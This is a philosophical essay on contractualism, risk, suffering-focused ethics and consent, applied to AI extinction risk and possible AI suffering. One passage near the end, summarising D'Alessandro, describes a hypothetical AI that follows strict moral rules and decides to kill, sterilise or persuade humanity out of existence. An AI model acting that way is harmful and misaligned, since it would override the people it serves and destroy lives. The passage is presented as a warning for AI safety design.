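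Rüger also argues that the ex ante version brings back the trade-offs that contractualists wanted to avoid. A villain has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of them weaker than the rest. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 strong boxes, where flying glass will slightly disfigure the hostages and leave them at 9.5 on the scale of 10. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist would spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. Each hostage's expected score is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. So ex ante contractualists must let one person die to spare 25 people a minor injury, only because nobody can see who is in the weak box.

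Steuwer (2021) proposes a repair in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Suppose a dust cloud over California will kill exactly one of forty million residents, the one with a certain genetic trait. Nobody knows who he is, but his fate is already settled, so Steuwer would let him object to certain death rather than to a one-in-forty-million risk. Contractualists ask whether an act is justifiable to each person, and that includes a person nobody can identify. The repair would protect the hostage in the weak box. It would not have helped anyone at the Trinity test, because the physicists were unsure whether everyone would burn, rather than which people would.

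Scanlon had a different objection to the ex ante version. Suppose a rule allows doctors to pick a few people at random and force them into painful and dangerous experiments. If the research benefits nearly everyone and the chance of being picked is tiny, the rule improves each person's prospects. Frick answers with a *decomposition test*, under which a policy is acceptable only if each action needed to carry it out is justifiable to everyone at the time somebody performs it. The rule fails this test because an unwilling subject's complaint when the doctors come for him is no weaker for his earlier low odds of being picked.

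The philosopher Frances Kamm reaches a similar conclusion in an ambulance example that Fried discusses in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* Kamm thinks a town may let its ambulance speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. But she thinks the town must not arrange for the driver to keep going when a pedestrian is standing in the road, even if the five patients would die because the driver braked.

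Under this test, an AI company that began with a favourable estimate would still need a new justification for continuing if its engineers discovered halfway through training that the system was far more dangerous than they had thought. But the test gives no protection if nobody discovers the danger in time, because each step could look like a good bet for everyone until the disaster happens.

### Ordinary risks

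Ex post contractualism would forbid many everyday activities. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from a passing aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths without ever flying, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of such an injury, so about ten of them will be hit. Losing an arm is worse than having to do without air travel, so on the ex post view Jeb could reasonably reject a principle that allows planes to fly. The same reasoning would forbid any activity that is sure to injure somebody badly if enough people do it.

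Scanlon tried to avoid this result by allowing dangerous projects whose organisers take reasonable precautions. He would let a company build new transmission towers even though some worker will probably suffer as badly as Jones. Fried objects that somebody must still decide how much money and convenience to give up for greater safety, and she doubts that contractualists would decide differently from people who simply add up costs and benefits. Suikkanen replies that banning activities such as air travel would also burden people severely, since these activities save lives and prevent other serious harms.

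Compensation makes ordinary risks easier to accept. If the airlines compensate Jeb properly, his burden is smaller and his complaint is weaker. Endörfer argues that the ex post version explains this better than the ex ante version. The ex ante version can justify only compensation discounted for the improbability of the injury, even though Jeb has lost a whole arm, which Endörfer calls the *callousness objection*. Compensation is of no use after an extinction, for the reasons given in the discussion of Nozick's scheme for selling claims.

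A further objection is that ex post contractualists let one person's protection depend on how many strangers share his risk. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a lottery with 100 million tickets in which the holder of the winning number dies. If Bill alone holds a ticket, it seems fine to ignore his tiny risk and prevent millions of other people from breaking a finger. If 99 million people hold one ticket each, there is a 99% chance that somebody dies, and ex post contractualists would stop the lottery rather than prevent the broken fingers. But Bill's risk is still one in 100 million, and so is every other ticket holder's, so it isn't clear who has a complaint strong enough to justify stopping the lottery.

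Suikkanen proposes a hybrid view that judges principles by how people's lives turn out, but also counts the risks they lived under as grounds for complaint. Someone who survives Russian roulette played on him can object to the danger, and someone who dies can object to both the danger and the death. A child who received Vaccine 1 has a paralysed leg and lived under a policy that made this certain. A child who died after Vaccine 2 suffered a worse harm but had faced only a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. If being at serious risk is a weighty enough complaint, the child with the paralysed leg has the stronger case, and Vaccine 2 is the right choice after all.

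It is odd to count the certain loss of a leg once as a harm and again as a risk. The proposal is also very flexible. Suikkanen points out that, for any view about when the many should outweigh the few, some way of weighting risk will give the same answer. This protects the hybrid from counterexamples, but people who disagree about AI could each choose weights that support the conclusion they already hold.

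### Aggregation or gridlock

Fried thinks that contractualists face a dilemma they can't escape. If people judge principles before knowing how things will turn out for them, each will favour those that give her the best prospects. When everyone faces much the same odds, these are roughly the principles that maximise total expected well-being, so the number of people affected matters after all. If people instead know how things will turn out for them, whoever would suffer most under a principle will veto it. Nearly every useful activity eventually kills somebody, so nearly everything would be forbidden. Fried borrows John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" for this outcome.

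She also rejects the common compromise of giving certain harms their full weight and discounting uncertain ones. No single act is certain to hurt anyone, since even a loaded gun can misfire, but almost every kind of act is certain to hurt someone if people do it often enough. If a flu vaccine kills one patient in a million, each patient faces a remote danger, while a government that vaccinates ten million people should expect ten deaths. These are two descriptions of the same programme, so whether it is permissible can't depend on which one we use.

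Vaccine 3 provides a partial answer. It scores 9.99 million points in total on Rüger's scale, compared with 8 million for Vaccine 1. Anyone who simply added up well-being would prefer Vaccine 3, but ex ante contractualists reject it because it sacrifices 1,000 known children. The theory therefore differs from aggregation when some people's prospects are much worse than others'. Fried grants that such cases exist but thinks they are rare among accidental injuries. Advanced AI could be such a case, since everyone would share the risk of extinction but the benefits would be very uneven.

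### The same expected deaths in two patterns

Suppose a technology exposes each of eight billion people to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. It might be a household device that occasionally electrocutes its owner, so each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. Or it might be a single AI system that will either behave safely or kill everyone, so the risks are perfectly correlated.

| | Independent risks | Perfectly correlated risks |
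|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected deaths | 8 million | 8 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | Practically zero | 99.9% |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Most likely number of deaths | Almost exactly 8 million | None |

If the risks are independent, the number of deaths will almost certainly fall between 7.99 and 8.01 million. If they are correlated so that either no one dies or all eight billion people do, 8 million is only the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

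Extinction follows the correlated pattern because a single event would kill everyone. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran says of catastrophes in general that either the asteroid hits or it doesn't, and either an AI goes rogue or it doesn't. Many other dangers from AI are closer to the independent pattern. For example, a fault in one driverless car may kill its passengers without affecting anyone on the next street.

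The ex ante view treats the household device and the AI system alike, as does a limit on each person's risk. On this view, each person has the same complaint about a 1 in 1,000 risk whether or not everyone else would die with her.

When ex post contractualists can't foresee the pattern of harm, Steuwer suggests that they rank people from worst off to best off in each possible outcome, then discount the complaint at each rank by the probability of harm at that rank. With the household device, the worst-off person is practically certain to die, and so are nearly eight million people ranked after her. Their complaints keep almost their full weight, so the device is very hard to justify. With the AI system, even the worst-off person has only a 0.1% chance of dying, so the strongest complaint is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Endörfer's version has a similar result.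 It gives full weight to harms that are "foreseeable", meaning that at least one person is almost certain to suffer them, and with the AI system there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will.

This form of ex post contractualism rules out the device that kills eight million people but may allow the one that risks killing everybody. A stricter form, which never discounts a possible death, would treat both as seriously as certain death, but it would do the same for everyday activities that carry a tiny risk of death, such as making toast.

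Steuwer found the same problem with smaller numbers. A government can deflect a comet in a way that makes one man lose his leg, or in a way that exposes each of forty million Californians to a one-in-forty-million risk of death. If automatic guns create these risks independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one Californian dies. If the risk comes from a gas that will either stay harmless or kill them all, there is almost no chance that anyone dies. The expected loss is one life in both cases. Many ex post contractualists would like to accept a principle that Steuwer calls *equal treatment for equal statistical loss*, on which two risks with the same expected loss deserve the same treatment, however the losses are spread across possible outcomes. The gas case shows that they can't accept this principle and also discount complaints in the way just described.

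Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, rejects the principle for another reason. In Zameska's example, someone must either fire a revolver once at a person in front of her, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy an opaque box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because contractualists owe a justification to actual people. If the box turns out to be empty, firing the revolver would have endangered a real person without protecting anyone. If the box contains a person, that person has no stronger complaint than the person facing the gun, so destroying the box is justifiable either way.

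Zameska admits that this reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it might hold a hundred people, and attributes this to contractualism's general rule against adding up complaints. A critic could also reply that the person who might be in the box is real whether or not he is inside, and has an interest in what people do to boxes that may contain him.

The argument gives no reason to treat the household device and the AI system differently, because the eight billion people at risk certainly exist in both cases. It matters more for future people. If uncertainty about whether someone will ever exist weakens her complaint, the huge number of possible descendants adds less to the case against risking extinction than it might seem. Their complaints are even harder to assess because present choices affect who will be born (the non-identity problem).

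None of these versions makes the correlated risk worse than the independent one, although many people would think it far worse to risk the whole human race than to lose a thousandth of it. Extinction seems especially bad because nobody would survive to carry anything on, and this is hard to state as any one person's complaint. A parent might object that her children would die too, but she could say the same about a risk to her family alone. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to one another, so a contractualist may still regard the end of humanity as a terrible loss for some other reason.

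### A gamble that improves everyone's prospects

The ex ante Pareto principle can support building an AI system that might kill everyone. Suppose that everyone alive has 40 years left, and that a new system would give each person two more years but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone immediately. Each person's expected remaining life rises from 40 years to 0.999 × 42, or about 41.96. If length of life is all that matters, the gamble improves everyone's prospects, so ex ante contractualists must recommend it over doing nothing. The same holds for any risk of extinction below 2/42, or about 4.8%. Larger gains in life expectancy, such as those Nick Bostrom has considered, would raise the limit much further.

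The gamble doesn't have to benefit everybody. A woman with 40 years left who gains nothing from the system loses an expected thousandth of those years, or about 15 days. Anyone who would gain two years has a much stronger complaint against stopping the project. Now suppose the risk of extinction is 10%, and the system would certainly extend a dying patient's life from one year to 31 if it didn't kill her. Without the system, she loses an expected 26.9 years. With it, a healthy child who has 75 years ahead of him and gains nothing loses an expected 7.5. Comparing only these two complaints, a contractualist would side with the patient, however many billions of children were in the same position. The ban on adding up complaints, which protected Jones from the football fans, now works against nearly everyone on Earth.

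Contractualists can resist this conclusion by comparing the gamble with options besides doing nothing. If building the system now carried a 3% risk, and delaying it a few years would reduce the risk to 1% with the same benefits, a person with 40 years left could expect 41.6 more years if it were delayed and 40.7 if it were built now. She could then reasonably object to building it now. But patients who would die during the delay would have a strong complaint against waiting.

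People could also have complaints that don't concern years of life. Scanlon's list includes having no control over one's own body, so a contractualist could count it as a burden that a few companies decide whether everyone lives. People could make that complaint even if the gamble were a good one, much as a passenger could complain about a driver who jumped the bridge without asking. It is less clear how much the complaint should count compared with 30 years of a patient's life. Ex ante contractualists who give it no weight treat an improvement in someone's prospects as if it were her consent.

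### Reducing a risk and creating one

Curran applies contractualism to people who want to prevent catastrophes, to challenge *longtermism*, the view that in many situations we ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future. Curran argues that even if future people can have complaints just as present people can, each of them has only a very weak claim to most efforts to help them.

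In Curran's example, 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. Giving them all a cheap pill would remove the risk and save an expected 5,000 lives. The same money could instead pay for a treatment that is almost certain to cure Arthur, who already has the disease. Ex ante contractualists must treat Arthur, because his complaint is about 20,000 times as strong as anyone else's. Ex post contractualists can give out the pills if the risks are independent, since about 5,000 people would otherwise die. But if the risks are perfectly correlated, so that either all 100 million die or nobody does, each person's complaint against dying is discounted by its 0.005% probability, and ex post contractualists must treat Arthur too. A small reduction in the risk of extinction has the same structure as this correlated case.

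Francis gives a starker case, in which one could either save a hundred Texans from certain death or remove a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will die. Protecting the New Yorkers saves 800 lives on average, but the usual ex ante and ex post views imply that one should save the Texans. Francis argues from other cases that one should protect the New Yorkers. The ex ante view goes wrong because it would save one known victim rather than hundreds of unknown ones. The ex post view goes wrong because, as in the lottery, it relies on a strong complaint that no individual has. To avoid both mistakes, one must accept that small risks of death, unlike headaches, are serious enough to be added up and weighed against certain death. Accepting this means giving up part of Scanlon's ban on aggregation, but not the part that protects Jones.

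Curran expects many readers to take the argument as a reason to reject contractualism. Suppose a government could spend money either on protecting a city of ten million people from a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all of them, or on an expensive treatment for one dying man, Donald. Surely it may protect the city. One possible defence is that a government runs many such programmes, and together they are likely to save lives. Curran concedes that this reasoning could also justify a useless project if it were grouped with useful ones. A better defence may be that engineers know how to protect a city from a volcano, and an eruption becomes likely over a long enough period. With catastrophes in the far future, the chance of success is small because people today have so little control over them. That is less obviously true of the AI systems companies are building now, where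 a decision taken this year could change the risk a good deal.

Even so, giving low priority to reducing a risk is very different from being allowed to create it. Suppose a charity can pay for either a telescope that would slightly reduce the risk of an asteroid strike or medicine that would save a child's life. If it buys the medicine, everyone else faces the same risk as before, and the charity can point to the child who would otherwise have died. Now suppose a mining company wants to steer an asteroid close to Earth, which would increase everyone's risk by the same small amount. Leaving the asteroid alone would not deprive anyone of medicine. The company has to show that someone would have a stronger complaint against leaving it alone than others have against bearing the risk, and lost profits would hardly be enough.

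An AI developer is like the mining company, except that its product might also save lives. Curran's argument therefore does not justify creating even a tiny risk of extinction. The developer would need to show that the patients it hopes to save have a stronger complaint against stopping development than anyone has against being exposed to the danger. Many people would also hold the developer to a higher standard than a charity that fails to help, because the developer would have created the danger.

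## The view that severe suffering outweighs benefits nobody asked for

Contractualists can compare a dying patient's complaint with a healthy child's by measuring both in years of life. Some people think this leaves out the most important difference, between relieving misery and giving more to people who are already doing well. *Suffering-focused ethics* is a family of views that give priority to reducing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, explain that the main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. Someone who holds such a view would ask whether an AI project could lead to torment, and would not approve it just because it might bring great wealth or pleasure.

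### Why suffering might count for more

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. He wanted governments to minimize avoidable suffering for everyone instead of seeking the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Suppose a nurse has a free hour and can either ease the pain of a patient with severe burns or play the piano for a ward of people who are nearly ready to go home. Almost everyone would send her to the burns patient, and few would change their minds if the ward were larger.

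The example is weaker than it looks, because severe burns may hurt far more than piano music pleases. Suffering and happiness could then still count equally, amount for amount. Someone who believed this would send her to the piano if the ward had enough patients. Nobody can measure suffering and happiness on a common scale, so we can't settle whether this explanation is right.

Knutsson compares a lifeless planet with one full of people in agony. The lifeless planet contains no happiness, but he thinks it unreasonable to call its condition a disaster, or to say that it would be a disaster if the planet stayed lifeless. The agony on the other planet plainly would be a disaster. So a lack of happiness does not seem bad in the way that suffering is. A critic could accept this and still think happiness worth creating, just as a symphony can be worth writing even if nobody would call its absence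 a tragedy.

Versions of this view differ greatly in strength. The mildest, which the political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld defended in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999), is that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. On this *weighted view*, enough happiness could still make up for any suffering.

The *threshold view* is that no amount of happiness can make up for suffering beyond a certain severity. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, argues that it is wrong to create happiness when doing so causes suffering, and defends a principle of sympathy for intense suffering. This principle gives priority to people who find their suffering unbearable, could not agree to it however hard they tried, and feel at that moment that nothing good could make up for it. Popper came close to the threshold view when he wrote that one man's pleasure cannot outweigh another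 man's pain.

Strict *negative utilitarianism* holds that only suffering counts, so the right act is whichever leaves the least of it. Knutsson has some sympathy with the idea behind it because he doubts that anything has positive value, though his 2025 analysis of risk does not depend on that doubt. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* lists several academic philosophers who hold negative utilitarian or similar views, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) describes most suffering-focused views as pluralistic, meaning they hold that other things matter morally too.

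Suppose a technology would give a million people a year of bliss each and one person a year of equally intense agony. If suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness, the bliss still outweighs the agony by a thousand to one. On the threshold view, no number of blissful people could outweigh the agony. A strict negative utilitarian would give the bliss no weight and would object even if the only harm were a single headache.

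The choices people make about their own lives seem to be evidence against the two stronger views. People climb mountains and run marathons, and some would accept an hour of agony in return for twenty good years. Defenders of the threshold view can answer that these people choose for themselves, usually before the pain begins, and that many would reverse their choice during the pain if they could. Even someone who would happily accept this bargain for herself may hesitate to accept it for a stranger.

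### A gift that breaks an arm

In 1999 the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin published an argument that connects suffering with consent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, a handout for a course in the philosophy of law, begins with the legal question behind it. A boy has a painful, untreatable condition that he could not have been born without, but his life is still worth living. Can he sue the people responsible for his birth? The common answer is no. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared those people to a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from the water. Nobody thinks the woman should sue, because the rescuer did her more good than harm.

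Shiffrin denies that the two cases are alike, and her argument starts from a different account of harm. On the usual accounts, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she was before, or than she would otherwise have been. Singh (2018) explains in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* that Shiffrin instead identifies harm with certain conditions, such as broken limbs, pain, disability and death. These conditions open a gap between a person's life and her will, and make her endure rather than act. On this account, the rescuer both harms and benefits the woman, and he is justified because drowning would have been a greater harm than a broken arm.

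A pure benefit does not justify as much. A doctor may burn an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to keep his face from burning, but not to make his face extremely attractive. Shiffrin's other examples of pure benefits include an exceptional memory, twenty extra IQ points, and the ability to drink heavily without side effects. Few people would think it right to break a stranger's arm to give him any of these, even though he might be glad of them afterwards.

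Shiffrin's main example is about a man called Wealthy, who wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island. They are comfortable and need nothing. He cannot ask them first, and he can deliver the gift only by dropping a hundred cubes of gold from the air. He takes great care to avoid hitting anyone, but he knows that a cube could maim or kill. Most of the islanders are surprised and delighted, but one cube hits a man called Unlucky and breaks his arm. Unlucky keeps the gold and may be better off overall.

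1. It is generally permissible to harm someone without her consent in order to save her from a greater harm.
2. It is generally wrong to inflict serious harm on someone without her consent only to give her a pure benefit, even a large one.
3. The gold was a pure benefit, because the islanders were in no need.
4. Unlucky did not consent to the danger or to the broken arm.
5. Therefore Wealthy wronged Unlucky and owes him damages, however careful he was.

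The argument depends on both the injury and the lack of consent. If Unlucky had agreed to stand under the aeroplane, he would have had little to complain about, since a person may accept a harm for the sake of a benefit that nobody else may force on her. If Wealthy had been dropping medicine during an epidemic, he would have had a good defence. The argument therefore appeals both to people who worry about suffering and to people who worry about consent, though neither group has to accept all of the other's beliefs.

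The gold case may owe some of its force to other features. Wealthy risked killing people, and most of them would not accept much risk of death for a gold cube. It may also be impossible to say whether a man with a broken arm and a fortune is better off than before, whereas a drowning woman is obviously better off with a broken arm than dead. Or hypothetical consent may explain the difference, because it is much easier to guess that a drowning woman wants to live than to guess who would accept a broken arm for gold. Shiffrin answers that the two cases would still differ if consent were equally likely in both. She adds that the value of a benefit depends more on personal taste than the badness of an injury does, so guesses about consent are less reliable when only benefits are at stake.

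Much of what AI companies promise to people in rich countries is like Wealthy's gold, but a cure for cancer would save patients from a terrible harm, so a company pursuing one may seem to have the rescuer's defence. Singh's version of the principle allows harming someone only to save that same person from something worse. It would let the company endanger cancer patients for the sake of a cure, but not healthy people. Knutsson is more permissive and approves of the driver who slightly endangers pedestrians to spare a passenger chronic pain. But he requires the extra danger to be marginal, which rules out a serious chance of killing everyone.

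### Extinction, s-risks and personal disasters

Knutsson's 2025 analysis extends these ideas to whole populations. He starts with *personal disasters*, which are disasters for one individual, such as a serious illness or the experience of famine. Doctors can often prevent these without endangering anybody else. Treating an old man's joint pain or protecting a family's house from a flood creates no new threat to the world. Knutsson uses such work as a reference point, so anyone with a more ambitious project has to show that it is more important than relieving existing misery.

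He then considers the effects of extinction separately. It would involve a great many deaths and perhaps much suffering, and he counts each of these as a disaster for the person concerned. He considers ten billion deaths far worse than ten million, but not worse still because no humans would be left. Extinction would also mean that no happy people live in the future, but he does not consider this, or a lifeless planet, a disaster. Knutsson doubts that civilisation or the species has value apart from what it does for individuals, though some people would mourn its loss. He compares accepting other people's misery for the sake of civilisation with accepting it for national glory, which most people now find repugnant.

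He worries most about the s-risk. He treats the power to create vast numbers of new beings as a basic risk factor, because a fixed population limits how many can suffer at once. Others are war between powers with advanced technology and the influence of sadistic or vengeful people. Future beings might also be able to suffer more intensely than any creature can now.

Knutsson points out that these beings would probably never have had a chance of a wonderful life that could lead them to accept the danger. If people settled the galaxy, the history in which this went very well and the one in which it went very badly would diverge so early that different individuals would be born in each. The gamble therefore exposes some individuals to torment purely for the benefit of others. In Frick's second vaccine case, by contrast, every child who might die was also a child who might be saved.

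Knutsson concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Such measures include preventing great wars, improving political institutions, developing certain safety mechanisms for AI, and helping victims of aggression in ways that also make them harder to attack again. Rushing to settle other planets as insurance against a disaster on Earth would probably not qualify, because it would lead sooner to the enormous populations that make an s-risk possible.

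On a strict reading, the condition forbids too much. Knutsson admits that anyone whose life doctors save may go on to harm others, for example by buying animal products, and may have descendants who suffer. If the condition ruled out every increase in risk, it would forbid every vaccine. The word "generally" leaves room for judgement, but he does not say how large an increase is acceptable. He also sees something selfish in humanity prolonging its existence at the expense of future victims. But most people would not call a woman selfish for wanting to stay alive, even if her grandchildren might be unhappy.

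For AI, the two concerns often support the same choice. A company that declines to build a dangerous system avoids risking eight billion deaths and creates no new victims. The concerns support different choices when somebody proposes to prevent extinction by building something. Suppose one design for a superintelligence has a 1% chance of killing everyone painlessly, while another cuts this to 0.1% but adds a 0.1% chance of keeping trillions of beings alive in misery. People who care mainly about survival would choose the second design. Anyone who gives priority to preventing severe suffering would choose the first over the second, but would rather build neither.

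### The painless end of the world

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart replied to Popper with a case that critics still use. A ruler has a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying of natural causes, and using the weapon would prevent that suffering. If the ruler's only duty is to minimise suffering, he must use it. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, calls this the most common argument against negative utilitarianism.

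Smart's case is almost as awkward for a threshold view that considers only outcomes, because among eight billion people some will certainly suffer unbearably. On the weighted view, the right choice depends on how much more suffering counts than happiness, and on how much of each the future contains. If suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, and the future contains a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, the ruler should not use the weapon.

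People who care about consent as well as suffering can answer that nobody has agreed to die. This gives the ruler a reason not to fire, but it does not explain why anyone should be sorry if lightning set the weapon off. The answer also becomes harder to defend as the stakes rise. If no amount of happiness can make up for one person's torture, it is not clear why the wishes of eight billion people should outweigh the torture of the thousands whom the weapon would spare. A pluralist has to give consent enormous weight to reach that conclusion, and the more weight she gives it, the less her view puts suffering first.

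Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, face an equally bad case. Suppose someone could kill every sentient being on Earth and replace them with others, such as genetically modified animals or sentient machines, whose lives would contain slightly more well-being in total. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. So anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism because of Smart's ruler needs to explain why the replacement is less objectionable. This is a good answer to utilitarians, and it matters for AI because some people hope that digital minds will one day flourish in vast numbers. But it doesn't answer people who believe in rights, because they can condemn both massacres.

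In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to repair negative utilitarianism. His revised version aims to reduce the frustration of needs rather than to minimise suffering, and these needs include the need not to have other people override one's autonomy. The ruler would frustrate that need in nearly everyone. The change makes the theory much more humane, but it adds something like a requirement of consent, which strict negative utilitarians had hoped to do without.

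### A sequence of slightly milder pains

Defenders of the threshold view also have to say where the threshold lies. Suppose pain runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 70, and a thousand happy days can make up for one person's day at 69. A trillion happy days would then make up for a billion people each spending a day at 69, but no number of happy days could make up for one person's day at 70. One day at 70 must therefore be worse than a billion days at 69, although nobody could feel the difference between the two levels.

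Critics can make the same point without setting a threshold. One person in agony at level 100 seems less bad than ten people at level 99. Ten people at 99 seem less bad than a hundred at 98, and so on down the scale. After 99 steps there are 10<sup>99</sup> people at level 1, each with something like an itch. If every step makes matters worse, the itches together are worse than the agony. Anyone who thinks enough happiness could make up for the itches must then accept that it could make up for the agony too.

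Defenders can deny one of the steps. A small change in intensity sometimes makes a large difference, as when a person who has been enduring pain finds that she can't bear it any longer. Vinding's principle puts the threshold at roughly this point, where a person becomes unable to consent to her own pain. That is much better than choosing an arbitrary number. But people reach this point at different intensities, and the same person may reach it sooner on a bad day, so the threshold would be blurred. The difficulty would remain, but it would be more like the familiar puzzle of how many grains make a heap.

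The sequence is also a problem for people with no special interest in suffering. Scanlon would rescue Jones from the electric shocks however many football fans were watching, and a series of small steps leads from severe shocks to mild disappointment. If that series does not refute Scanlon, it is unclear why a similar one should refute Vinding. People who think both views are refuted can still hold the weighted view, which needs no threshold.

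Risk extends the paralysis problem to everyday choices. Driving to a party creates a tiny chance that somebody will burn to death in a crash. If no amount of pleasure can make up for such a death, and a small chance of it counts in proportion to its probability, then no party is worth driving to. A defender of the view might ignore tiny chances, but these add up when enough people are exposed to them, as in the river case. Alternatively, she might always choose the act with the lowest expected amount of extreme suffering. This would end the paralysis, but she could enjoy herself only when it made no difference to that amount. Someone who reasoned like this about AI would put even a very unlikely s-risk ahead of every benefit except the prevention of other extreme suffering.

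### Whether having children wrongs them

Every child will experience some pain, and nobody can ask her beforehand whether she accepts it. Her parents are not rescuing her from anything, because she does not exist before her conception. By Shiffrin's principle, having a child therefore looks like dropping gold on an island. *Anti-natalism* is the view that it is almost always wrong to have children.

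Shiffrin herself stops short of this view. She considers procreation morally problematic but thinks it can be permissible if the parents commit to sharing or relieving their child's burdens. She thinks this helps to explain why the law may force parents to pay child support. Singh doubts that the commitment is enough, since a man who breaks someone's arm does not make the act permissible by compensating the victim later. Yet making the commitment in advance seems to matter, as it does when a driver takes out insurance before setting off, even though he would still be wrong to drive recklessly.

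Most parents probably assume that their child would agree to be born if anyone could ask her. They make similar assumptions after the birth, for instance when they keep a teenager at home to study so she can get into a good college. Singh replies that such interference is mild, whereas the harms of a life include grave illness and death. The philosopher David DeGrazia suggests that parents expose a child to these harms but do not inflict them. That is true of most illnesses, but Wealthy could similarly claim only to have exposed people to the falling gold.

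A simpler response starts from the belief that having children is permissible. Many people are more confident of this than of any principle drawn from a story about gold, so they can conclude that the principle is too strong and that a large enough pure benefit sometimes justifies a risk to someone who has not consented. This seems reasonable to anyone who doesn't already have doubts about procreation, but it leaves open how large the benefit must be. A parent can also say that the child who bears the risk also receives the life. Wealthy can say something similar to Unlucky, but an AI company can't say it to a person who would gain nothing from its product.

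*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) turns the same objection into a warning about AI systems that follow such rules. Many moral theories hold that harms count for much more than benefits. If so, an act that harms someone is wrong unless its benefits are far greater than its harms. Creating a person causes all her pains and pleasures, and in a typical life the pleasures are not far greater than the pains. Creating her would then be wrong, even if her life is quite good. David Benatar, the best-known anti-natalist, claims that most lives are very bad, but this argument does not depend on that claim.

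A human who accepted this view would probably stay childless. A powerful AI system might have reasons to do more, because it could expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to settle the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds. It might decide to disable humanity first to avoid taking part. Killing about 10<sup>10</sup> people painlessly would look like an easy choice if the alternative were helping to create 10<sup>23</sup> beings who would suffer. If its rules forbade killing, it might try to sterilise everyone, or persuade a small group of leaders that people should stop having children. D'Alessandro thinks that even an extinction people agreed to could be a tragedy if a superhumanly persuasive system had talked them into it.

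These scenarios assume a system that follows one moral theory rigidly. Most people who found that their principles recommended the end of humanity would take this as evidence against the principles, but D'Alessandro warns that nobody can count on an AI system to do so. Adding an absolute ban on dangerous acts brings back the problem of how to treat small probabilities. Counting harms only twice as heavily as benefits would permit many births, though the closer the two weights come to equal, the more the theory resembles a search for the best total outcome. D'Alessandro's warning is mainly about what to build into machines. It does not show that the principles are false, and anyone who took consent seriously would strongly object to forced sterilisation as well as to births without consent. The most dangerous system would have a rule against causing suffering without consent but no equally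 strong rule against controlling people.

### AI systems that may be able to suffer

A company that created an AI system able to suffer would be in something like a parent's position, but with a weaker excuse, because it would be making the system mainly for its customers' benefit. It could also run millions of copies. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium on *synthetic phenomenology*, the creation of conscious experience in machines. According to *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (Wolfson, 2026), Metzinger wants the moratorium to last until 2050, because people should not risk a "second explosion of conscious suffering on this planet" before they understand consciousness far better. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly proposes that developers avoid building any system whose moral status would be uncertain.

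The risk of suffering is highly correlated across copies of one system. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model can suffer when it does tedious work, and a company runs ten million copies on such work. The expected number of sufferers is 100,000, but because the copies are alike, there is a 99% chance that none suffer and a 1% chance that all ten million do. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability would not be greatly troubled. Someone who puts suffering first would find running the copies very hard to justify, especially if they were writing advertisements. If they were designing a treatment for chronic pain, the benefit would not be a pure one, and the company would have to compare the suffering it might cause with the suffering it expected to relieve.

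Wolfson doubts that a moratorium would hold. Consciousness might appear as a side effect of making systems more capable, as Metzinger himself accepts, and companies in a race have little reason to stop voluntarily. This is a good reason to prepare for a moratorium to fail, but not to give up on one, since a ban that many developers obeyed could still prevent a great deal of suffering. If people give full moral status to machines that feel nothing, however, they may sacrifice real human interests to protect them.

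*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey on these questions. The respondents were 825 US adults, representative by sex, age, ethnicity and politics, and 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 6% of those who received the invitation. The questions concerned systems with subjective experience, meaning that they perceive things, such as sights and sounds, or feel things, such as pleasure and pain, from their own point of view.

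| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median probability that none will ever exist | 10% | 25% |
| Developers should never choose to build one | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| Developers should introduce safeguards now | 68% agree | 85% agree |

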